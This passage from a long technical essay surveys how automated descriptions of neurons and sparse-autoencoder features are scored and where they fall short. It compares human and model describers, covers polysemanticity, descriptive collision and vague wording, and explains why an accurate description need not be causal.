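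Chen also found no evidence that the clues change which features score highest, but the test was weak, because it failed to detect a clue that Chen had planted. The safest reading is that we can infer little about a description from a fuzzing score of 0.84 alone, and that the clues may or may not affect published rankings.

Better test data can show whether the description matters. Chen cut passages at random positions, so that the peak activation could fall anywhere, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore helped on these passages. Chen recommends always reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description alongside the score obtained with the description.

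### People as judges

People can also judge descriptions over the whole range of activation, but calculating a correlation directly requires someone to judge whether every test picture fits the description. With 50,000 pictures, this costs about $600 per description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), develop the sampling approach of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* to make such studies affordable.

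The method uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches a picture, to choose the pictures likely to affect the correlation most. It then corrects for the uneven selection by weighting the pictures, so one that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample gets a tenth of the weight. This cuts the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13.

Raters also make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* puts the error rate on Mechanical Turk at about 23 per cent, which means that most of the pictures a rater accepts for a rare concept don't contain it. If 10 of 1,000 pictures contain the concept, a single rater will accept about 8 of them, along with about 228 of the other 990. A majority vote is not enough to fix this. If 5 per cent of pictures are assumed to contain the concept, Bayes' theorem gives only a 15 per cent chance that a picture contains it when two of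 three raters say so, and a 66 per cent chance when all three do. The paper's method uses these probabilities in place of votes, and can use SigLIP's estimate for each picture as the starting assumption. This cuts the number of ratings needed to about a third. With both savings, the main study cost $2,160, while a conventional study of the same accuracy would have cost about $90,000.

The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. It first used SigLIP to compare description methods automatically and select five. MILAN ranked last in this comparison on both networks. Three raters then judged 180 pictures for each of the 1,000 descriptions. The table shows the average correlation between their judgements and the neurons' activations, with and without SigLIP's estimates as the starting assumption.

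| Method | With SigLIP's estimates | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations, here limited to one concept per neuron, is the only one of the five methods designed to fit all of a neuron's activations instead of just the strongest. INVERT picks labels from a dataset. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect have language models write the descriptions, and neither did better than the simpler methods. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the descriptions, which vary in quality and are too specific because both methods focus on the strongest activations.

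Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than it appears in the first column. The version in the study used SigLIP to find its descriptions, so using SigLIP again to interpret the ratings may favour it. Without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network. Oikarinen and Weng also devised both leading methods, though they helped devise Describe-and-Dissect too, and it did poorly.

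All of these correlations are low, and even 0.21 corresponds to only about 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. The raters were not experts, which may have lowered the scores of more technical descriptions, and the study covered only late layers of two classifiers. The language-model methods might work better on SAE features, whose strongest activations are more likely to be representative of the rest.

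## Whether people or models describe units better

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons than people did. They had hired contractors to write descriptions and to evaluate them. In most later comparisons, models have matched or outscored people.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) compared MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V that runs experiments to test hypotheses about a vision unit, with eight interpretability researchers who had the same tools. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, from a fall 2025 research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared human experts with an agent and with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing features from examples.

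| Comparison | People | Judge and score | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 31 features of the language model BERT | Researchers on an earlier paper, writing for their own purposes | Unit's response to sentences by GPT-3, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, 100 Llama neurons | One of the researchers, with the model's exemplars and access to the simulator | Trained simulator, correlation | 0.55 | 0.61 |
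| The same 100 neurons | The same person | Untrained Llama 70B, correlation | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Paulo and colleagues, 100 SAE features | People labelling by hand | Llama 70B, fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| The same study | The same people | Llama 70B, simulation | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues, artificial vision neurons | Eight researchers with MAIA's tools | Crowd workers who saw the right answer, share of choices | 0.47 | 0.53 |
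| Parkhamchuk and Payne, 27 SAE features | Experts using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering | Claude Haiku 4.5, detection | 0.58 | 0.85 (Delphi), 0.81 (agent) |

The results suggest that a model given exemplars describes a unit about as well as a person who spends a few minutes on it. They don't show that models do better than a careful expert, although the last row of the table seems to. The newest explainer in the table is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so stronger models may write better descriptions.

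### Models as judges

The experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study lost by the widest margin, and had the best score on only one of the 27 features. For one feature, an expert listed three triggers: the "so" of "so far", the "thus" of "thus far" and the "to" of "to date". The expert's description scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent.

Any passage containing "so far" fits both descriptions, and "thus far" and "to date" are probably too rare in random text to cause many false alarms. So most of the gap probably comes from Haiku misapplying the longer description. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that the scorer penalises the qualifications that make a description accurate.

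In another case, the test didn't suit the expert's description, which said that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That is a claim about the feature's output, but detection measures how well a description identifies the passages that make the feature fire. So the expert's description scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5 per cent.

Haiku wrote the descriptions for both automated methods and also judged all three sets. The study's third score uses a model that measures how similar a description is to each passage, so it doesn't depend on Haiku's judgment. On that score, the experts' descriptions got 85.9 per cent and those from both automated methods got 87.5. This is weak evidence that Haiku's reading of the descriptions caused much of the gap, because Paulo and colleagues found that similarity scores of this kind had a rank correlation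 of only 0.32 with human ratings, about half that of detection scores.

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions better by five criteria, but they chose the criteria themselves, and the experts were trying to meet them. A fairer test would use readers who didn't know who had written each description.

Choi and colleagues' result depends less on the choice of judge. They had trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions, which could have biased it toward that style. When they used the Llama model without this training as the judge, the machine-written descriptions' lead over the human ones shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, and they scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons instead of 75. The lead was still statistically significant, though the second judge was also a language model.

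Model judges agree with people to some extent. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues checked that people preferred the descriptions their method scored highly. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the explain-and-judge procedure on 30 SAE features, and GPT-5-mini matched their predictions 97.3 per cent of the time, but the scores correlated at only 0.74. A high match rate would be easy to reach if most of the test passages did not activate the features.

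A model can also be much more lenient than experts. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) had a large Qwen model and three psychologists judge whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, the psychologists agreed on 138, and both accepted 103. The model accepted three quarters of the features that the psychologists did, but they rejected 64 per cent of its choices.

Human judges also make errors. *Beyond Top Activations* estimated in its design analysis that its measured correlations would be off by 20 to 25 per cent.

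### Drafts and time

Singh and colleagues' method, SASC, drafts several descriptions of a feature and keeps the one with the highest score. The comparison with people used the same score, which the people had never seen. SASC won on 19 features and people won on 12, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. SASC's lead in average score is larger, but that score doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

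Choi and colleagues compared people and models more carefully. Four experts each described some neurons, and the one whose descriptions scored well most consistently then described all 100. This expert could check drafts against the simulator and revise them. For both the expert and the model, the researchers chose the draft that scored best on one set of passages and reported its score on another.

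But the model had 25 drafts per neuron, while the person wrote an average of three in about 3.6 minutes. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises quickly over the first few drafts and then levels off. The person therefore stopped while extra drafts still help a lot, and some of the model's lead may come from having more attempts. Paulo and colleagues didn't select among drafts this way, and their human descriptions scored higher than the model's on simulation.

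The extra drafts are a fair advantage if the comparison is between descriptions produced on the same budget. At $15 an hour, 3.6 minutes of work costs 90 cents, while Choi and colleagues' pipeline described a neuron for less than five cents.

In its first comparison, EleutherAI had one researcher describe 35 features and found the results similar to the models'. It cautioned that people don't always write to maximise fuzzing and detection scores, and that the descriptions they consider good might need a different test.

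### Units with known answers

To avoid relying on a model's judgement, researchers can build units whose correct description is known. Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 artificial neurons from an image-recognition system that finds whatever a phrase names. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Some respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

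The eight researchers described a quarter of these neurons. Ten crowd workers compared each pair of descriptions with the correct answer, and chose MAIA's over the researcher's 53 per cent of the time. The paper reports a very small margin of error, but about 210 judgements would normally give one of around seven percentage points, so this result is a tie. The workers chose the researchers' descriptions over MILAN's 83 per cent of the time, and MAIA's over MILAN's 73 per cent of the time.

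The test's artificial neurons are probably easier to describe than real units. The correct description of each is only a few words long and comes from descriptions that people wrote for MILANNOTATIONS. The recognition system also had to be able to find the concept, which ruled out edge detectors and units for radial patterns like those of bicycle wheels and flower petals. People tend to miss these properties when they name objects, so the test can't show whether a model would describe them better.

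Bills and colleagues wrote "neuron puzzles", which have known but not necessarily simple answers. In one, the neuron fires when an unexpected word replaces a key word in a common idiom. However, the human baseline came from a single person.

For real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 pick seven picture prompts that fitted each description and seven that didn't. They then generated the pictures and measured the neuron's response to them. The table shows how much more strongly, on average, neurons in the image classifier ResNet-152 responded to the fitting pictures than to the others.

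| Block of layers | MAIA | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| 4 (latest) | 5.36 | 5.90 |

In the classifier's two earliest blocks, pictures that fitted people's descriptions activated the neurons *less* than unrelated pictures did. The same was true in the first two blocks of an image model called CLIP. In the classifier's later blocks, where more units respond to objects, people did better than MAIA. This pattern fits Bau and colleagues' finding that people agree more about objects than about textures. However, the human figures come from only about four to eight neurons per block, and people also beat MAIA on the classifier's first layer, which comes before these blocks.

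### Different kinds of mistake

People make mistakes partly out of habit, such as naming the objects in a picture when the unit responds to a shape, and partly from fatigue, which affected even Cammarata's sorting of curves. People also often disagree with each other, as the annotators of MILANNOTATIONS did.

A labelling habit that most people share is harder to detect than disagreement, because it makes their labels look reliable. If a unit responds to lines spreading from a centre and every annotator writes "flowers", a model that also writes "flowers" will agree with them perfectly, but its label won't predict the unit's response to bicycle wheels. MILAN's results suggest that this matters in practice, since its descriptions agreed with people's better than Network Dissection's did but fitted the units' activations less well.

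Models often write descriptions that are too broad. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature fires on phrases such as "is needed", but their explainer described it as verbs that connect a subject with further information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because it fits the marked words, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly any sentence contains such a verb.

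Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features by hand and rejected 19:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature that seemed to be about the model's next word.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long. One used 89 words where the researchers needed 14.

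The human descriptions of these features didn't go through the same check, so the 38 per cent failure rate doesn't show that they fail less often.

Models can also read too much into a few examples. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that when MAIA generated a picture that activated a neuron more than any exemplar had, it sometimes stopped testing and described that one picture.

The prompt can also change how a model describes a neuron. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 described one neuron as "words ending in 'amy'" with one prompt layout and as "adjectives related to texture" with another. Both descriptions fit "creamy", but only the first would lead you to expect the neuron to fire on "infamy". A person might also make either guess, but here the same model made both from the same evidence.

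### The same evidence

Better writing can't supply information that the exemplars lack. Choi and colleagues' annotator and model saw the same exemplars, which were only the passages with the strongest activations. Their descriptions tended to score high or low on the same neurons, which suggests that the neuron and the evidence mattered as well as the writer. The test passages wouldn't have exposed many shared mistakes, because 20 of every 25 also came from the top of the activation range.

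Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts could also examine a feature's weaker activations, which made up more than 98 per cent of the total. They found that the strongest activations often suggested a clean pattern, while the weaker ones were much noisier. Choi and colleagues had the same problem when they used their descriptions. Some neurons labelled as being about the Bible were also active on unrelated text.

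## What a short description leaves out

A description can fit every exemplar of a unit and still be incomplete, because the exemplars come only from the texts the researcher ran through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT in each of three collections of text. The sentences from each collection seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme differed between collections.

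Annotators also read the top sentences for other units and noted any patterns. They found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. A researcher who used only one collection of text could have published one of these patterns as the neuron's meaning, with convincing examples. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, were misleading in the same way.

Part of the cause is the way BERT arranges sentences. Imagine a map on which sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and a unit that measures how far north each sentence lies. In a collection of recipes, the northernmost sentences will be neighbours, so they might all be about baking bread. In a collection of news reports, they might all be about local elections. The unit tracks a broad trend across the map that may have no name, even though each group looks like evidence of a neat concept.

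Another cause is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English sentences, so sentences that contradict the description "baking bread" may never appear. Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame annotator mistakes. They recommend testing any description on several collections.

Some units may be less prone to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that these are more likely to behave consistently in any context. Its exemplars come from the Pile, a corpus assembled from many smaller ones, and each set of top passages came from at least two of them. This is only modest variety, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose. A mixed corpus can also hide a second meaning. If a unit fires slightly more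 strongly in one part of the corpus, that part may supply all the exemplars. Collecting exemplars separately from each part would avoid this.

### Several meanings in one unit

Even with ideal texts, one phrase may not be enough to describe a neuron. If a neuron fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, "cats" and "cars" each miss part of what it does, and any phrase broad enough to cover both would also cover many things it doesn't fire on.

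Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore give each unit five descriptions. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and pick 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1 per cent of the unit's average activation.
2. Use another model to represent each excerpt's meaning as a list of numbers, and sort the excerpts into five clusters.
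3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask what they share.

OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

PRISM always makes five clusters. A unit with one meaning gets five similar descriptions, which does little harm, but a unit with eight meanings still gets only five. Kopf and colleagues use the average similarity between the five descriptions to measure how polysemantic the unit is.

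To score a description, they generated texts that matched it and measured how often the unit responded more strongly to these than to ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the score for an earlier method that writes one description per unit. This is OpenAI's method for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' for the others, which also uses information about the unit's output.

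| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five descriptions will usually beat a single one. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, as high as a single GPT-4 description written for the right neuron. It is fairer to compare PRISM's real descriptions, at 0.85, with the shuffled ones, at 0.65. That difference shows that at least one of PRISM's five descriptions usually captures something real.

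A score of 0.85 for a set of five descriptions doesn't show that the unit has five meanings, or that the descriptions together cover everything it responds to. One good description and four useless ones could produce the same score. Measuring coverage would require checking how many of the texts that activate the unit fit at least one of the five descriptions.

As a small human check, one of the researchers labelled the clusters for six units without seeing Gemini's labels, then rated how mixed each unit was. The ratings correlated closely with PRISM's measure, but the labels sometimes differed. For one unit, both sets of labels included special occasions and US presidents, but the researcher's also included "encryption" and Gemini's included "personal experiences".

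### A bad description or a mixed unit

When a description scores badly, the explainer may have chosen the wrong words, or the unit may have no single meaning to describe. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these cases apart with several scores for each description. Three of them concern the unit's inputs:

- Clarity is high if texts that a model writes to fit the description activate the unit more than random texts do.
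- Responsiveness is high if, among existing texts, those that fit the description activate the unit more than those that don't.
- Purity is high if most of the existing texts that strongly activate the unit fit the description. This is close to recall as defined earlier.

A fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

One feature in their study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt". The explainer labeled it "belt". A model asked to write about belts will mostly produce sentences about clothing, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the existing texts that activate the feature contain the word. This pattern suggests that the feature is good but its description is imprecise.

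Another feature's description captured its main concept but had low purity, because the feature also fired strongly on other things. Puri and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemanticity, but the description could also be too narrow. For example, "tennis" would have low purity for a unit that fires on all sports.

Trying better explainers helps to show whether a unit's low purity comes from a weak explainer or from the lack of any short description that fits the unit. In one comparison, average purity was 0.35 with the smallest explainer, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.66 with an 8-billion-parameter version, so much of the low purity was due to the explainer. Gains after that were small, with 0.70 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.73 for GPT-4o. Units whose purity stays low with every explainer are the most likely to have no short description that fits, though there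 might still be one that no explainer has found.

Puri and colleagues also compared neurons with SAE features in a Gemma model. The SAE features had higher purity than the neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). SAE features seem to have simpler meanings that are harder to describe precisely. Increasing the number of features from 16,000 to 65,000 lowered clarity to 0.46, perhaps because larger SAEs divide concepts more finely.

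This helps explain the low scores for SAE features in the PRISM table. The test behind those scores uses generated texts, as the clarity score does, so it penalises imprecise wording. Kopf and colleagues took the scores as evidence that neurons are easier to interpret reliably, but by their own measure of polysemanticity, Gemma's SAE features had the most consistent descriptions of all the units they tested.

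### Whether neurons are poor units

The superposition hypothesis, introduced in the first section, explains why a neuron might respond to unrelated things. Suppose a network has four neurons and must represent six concepts. Four neurons make six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair, such as neurons 1 and 2 for cars, 1 and 3 for cats, and 3 and 4 for clocks. A later layer can then detect a car when neurons 1 and 2 are both active. If a car and a clock appear together, all four neurons fire and the code becomes ambiguous, but this seldom matters if each concept is rare.

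Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it fires on three concepts that may be unrelated. An accurate description of the neuron would list all three, but the list would reveal little about the network, which could have assigned the concepts to different pairs and worked just as well. It would be more useful to describe what each pair represents. In a real network, the equivalents of these pairs would be directions, which SAEs try to find.

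Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-4's descriptions somewhat supports the idea that concepts are spread over many neurons. For each description, they took the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions and trained a simple classifier to tell from their activations whether a text fitted the description. The classifier's F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.69 when the 16 neurons were picked at random from a layer. Information about a concept was therefore available almost anywhere, and the descriptions helped little in finding it.

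Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than people thought. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these.

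His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he added architectural improvements from later networks but kept the size and training data the same, the share of last-layer neurons he could easily interpret rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, since the smallest versions should then have done so most.

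Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more things during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

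He also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. *Zoom In* had argued against this kind of explanation, using images generated to excite the neuron. Researchers could test the new explanation with drawings of plain V shapes, much as the Circuits researchers tested curve detectors with drawings of curves.

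The same news summary reports several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of Huang's co-authors, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. These objections are about the work overall and don't identify a particular neuron that Cammarata has misread.

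In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, used to reach its conclusions, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so a description that holds only on ordinary text may fail where people most need it. This is the same problem as with BERT, but harder because nobody can list every unusual kind of text in advance.

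inneratom-ai found a related problem in models that route each token to a few blocks of neurons. The neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens by similarity without using the router made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, and has announced a separate labelling study of the 90 per cent figure.

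That figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says that including weaker activations brings in related things, such as MAGA hats for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, and warns against treating the number as precise. Goodfire has since measured how well its neuron descriptions predict activation. Shone and Dunlap found few neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once, which supports a similar view of outputs.

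Even if Cammarata is right that a neuron's responses to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" share one history, the neuron still has no obvious short label. A reader told only that it detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself".

### One description for many units

A phrase can also describe a unit accurately without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision and measures it in bits. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely candidates, so picking one feature out of eight takes three bits.

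Suppose that an SAE has eight features with these descriptions:

| Description | Features that share it | Bits still needed to identify one |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 4 | 2 |
| "she" | 2 | 1 |
| "days of the week" | 1 | 0 |
| "dollar signs" | 1 | 0 |

If you pick a feature at random and read its description, the average number of bits still missing is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 1.25. The descriptions therefore supply 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 of the 3 bits, or 58 per cent. In general, with N features of which n(a) share description a, the information supplied is

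log₂ N − Σ (n(a)/N) × log₂ n(a)

where the sum runs over the different descriptions. McCann calls this the descriptive resolution.

McCann applied the formula to 722 features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, using descriptions that experts had written for an earlier project. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82 per cent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits, and the descriptions supplied 6.65 of them, or 70 per cent. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

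The percentage depends on which features are in the collection. The 15 most common descriptions all concern whether words are singular or plural, or the gender of a person, so the experts had evidently concentrated on a few areas of grammar. Features drawn at random would probably share descriptions less often. But 235 descriptions can supply at most 7.9 bits, however many features there are, and that is only 40 per cent of the information needed to pick one feature out of a million.

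Of the 106 descriptions that occurred more than once, 60 covered features in at least two layers, and recording the layer would tell many of those features apart. Features that share both a description and a layer, such as the ten labelled "she", are harder to distinguish.

The experts' notes show what some of the labels left out. Among the "plural nouns" features, one note mentioned algebra, another scientific texts, and another several languages. In the whole collection, 70 features had notes, and 39 of those had a note with a qualifier such as "mostly" or "except".

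Detection scores don't measure whether a description distinguishes one feature from another, because each score compares a description with only one feature. McCann proves that if two features fire on exactly the same test texts and have the same description, they must get the same detection score. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would therefore not show which of the two features the phrase was meant to identify.

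The proof covers only the extreme case, as McCann acknowledges. If a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, the description "plural nouns" should score lower on any test that includes enough plural nouns from other contexts. But random test texts may contain too few of the relevant cases, as with "stop" outside "don't stop". If two features fire on the same inputs, no description of those inputs can distinguish them, so the researcher has to look at where the features are in the model or how they affect the output.

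McCann proposes two corrections. One, which needs no new tests, divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share the description. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would fall to about 0.009. This correction is crude. An explainer could escape the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural", which tells the reader nothing more. The correction also lowers the score of an accurate description when the model happens to contain several similar features.

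The better correction, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its closest neighbours:

1. Find the features that fire on the most similar set of texts, for example the nearest eight.
2. For each neighbour, take pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour.
3. Give a judge the original feature's description and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
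4. Count how often the judge rates the right text higher.

A description that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score higher than "plural nouns", because the judge can use the extra words. McCann estimates that testing eight neighbours with four pairs each takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score.

McCann has not yet run this test on real features or measured collision among machine-written descriptions. He expects collision to be worse there, because explainers work faster and from less evidence than the experts did. That seems plausible, but counting identical phrases could miss some collisions, because models often vary their wording. Two descriptions could be worded differently and still give a reader no way to tell the features apart.

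### Vague words

Readers may also disagree about what a description means. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which GPT-4 wrote for a neuron in GPT-2 XL. This could mean that the neuron fires on all sentence-ending punctuation, and most strongly on periods, or that it fires only on periods.

A reader can't tell from the phrase which reading is right, and the choice of reading can decide whether the description passes a test. Suppose the neuron fires only on full stops, and a tester uses ten full stops, ten question marks and ten exclamation marks. On the broad reading, all 30 fit the description and the neuron fires on ten, so the precision is 0.33. On the narrow reading, only the full stops fit, so the precision is 1.

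More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include pasta, mozzarella, or both. Another description refers to words "related to the prefix 'an'", which could mean words starting with those letters, such as "answer", or words with any negative prefix, such as "unhappy". The two readings predict almost completely different activations.

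People normally resolve such questions by asking the speaker what they meant. Huang and colleagues point out that the explainers they studied didn't allow follow-up questions, and that asking them would be cumbersome when a description is meant to guide technical work. Explainers could write in a restricted English with fixed meanings, but readers would need training to understand it. In that case, Huang and colleagues argue, it may be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

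Writing a description as a program works well for spelling, because a program can test whether a word begins with "an" and everyone who runs it will get the same answer. It works badly for sarcasm or a threatening tone, because nobody can write a short, exact rule for either. A program could call another language model to detect sarcasm, but the description's meaning would then depend on what that model counts as sarcasm.

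Mu and Andreas's formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is exact, but only prose could name the vertical rails that the pictures shared. Huang and colleagues accept that prose is intuitive and expressive, and note that its vagueness is part of what makes it flexible. But Kopf and colleagues warn that their prose descriptions may fail to capture complicated sentence structures or steps in an algorithm, which a formal notation might express more clearly.

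A practical compromise is to publish test cases with each description. Huang and colleagues already turn every description into a finite set of strings before testing it. If the set for "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" lists the question mark as a string that should not activate the neuron, readers can see which meaning the tester chose and run the same test on another model or collection of text.

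## Why an accurate description may not be causal

Suppose that a description has none of these faults, and a neuron labelled "years" really does fire on every mention of a year and on nothing else. It is tempting to conclude that the model depends on this neuron to deal with years. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The neuron fires on inputs about years.
2. So it carries information about years.
3. So the model uses it to handle years.
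4. So changing it will change behaviour that depends on years.

An accurate description supports only statement 1, and each later statement can be false even when the one before it is true. When OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, it warned that they "are simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks into three levels. A claim may be that two things are associated, that changing one changes the other, or that changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level. They put automatic descriptions at the lowest level, because a description can predict when a feature activates on new text without showing what the feature does in the model.

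### Correlated causes

A unit may fire on a concept because of something that usually accompanies it. Huang and colleagues found that the GPT-2 XL neuron GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and that the days it missed did not follow "on". Days often follow "on" in ordinary text, so the label could fit many of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly even if the neuron is responding to the grammar. Editing the neuron to change how the model handles Thursdays might instead change how the model handles websites.

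Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but responded about as strongly to "major" and "substantial" as to "minor". It fires on small changes, but its activation doesn't indicate whether a change is small. Huang and colleagues found at least six such cases among 100 descriptions they inspected that had missed some of a neuron's triggers.

An accurately described neuron can still carry less information than its label suggests. If a neuron labeled "years" has the same activation on every year, that activation can distinguish years from other words, but it can't show which year is present. Later layers therefore couldn't use it to compute which year comes after 2023.

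Correlations can also come from a common cause inside the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

### Encoded but unused

Researchers say that a network encodes a concept if they can read it from the activations, and uses the concept if that information affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of a unit that encodes information without affecting the output. Two units always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. An analysis of the first unit would suggest that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising it has no effect. Any description of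 the inputs that is accurate for one unit is equally accurate for the other, so the description can't show which unit affects the output.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. The information is already in the input text, and a layer can pass it along whether or not any later computation depends on it. Even the randomised networks in Heap and colleagues' study had features that tracked particular words.

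Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that best reveal a grammatical attribute are also the ones that affect it. They used a multilingual version of BERT, which represents each word with 768 neurons in every layer, and attributes such as tense, number and gender. They compared three ways of ranking the neurons:

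- Linear trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian repeatedly adds whichever neuron most improves a different classifier, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve.
- Probeless trains no classifier. It ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words.

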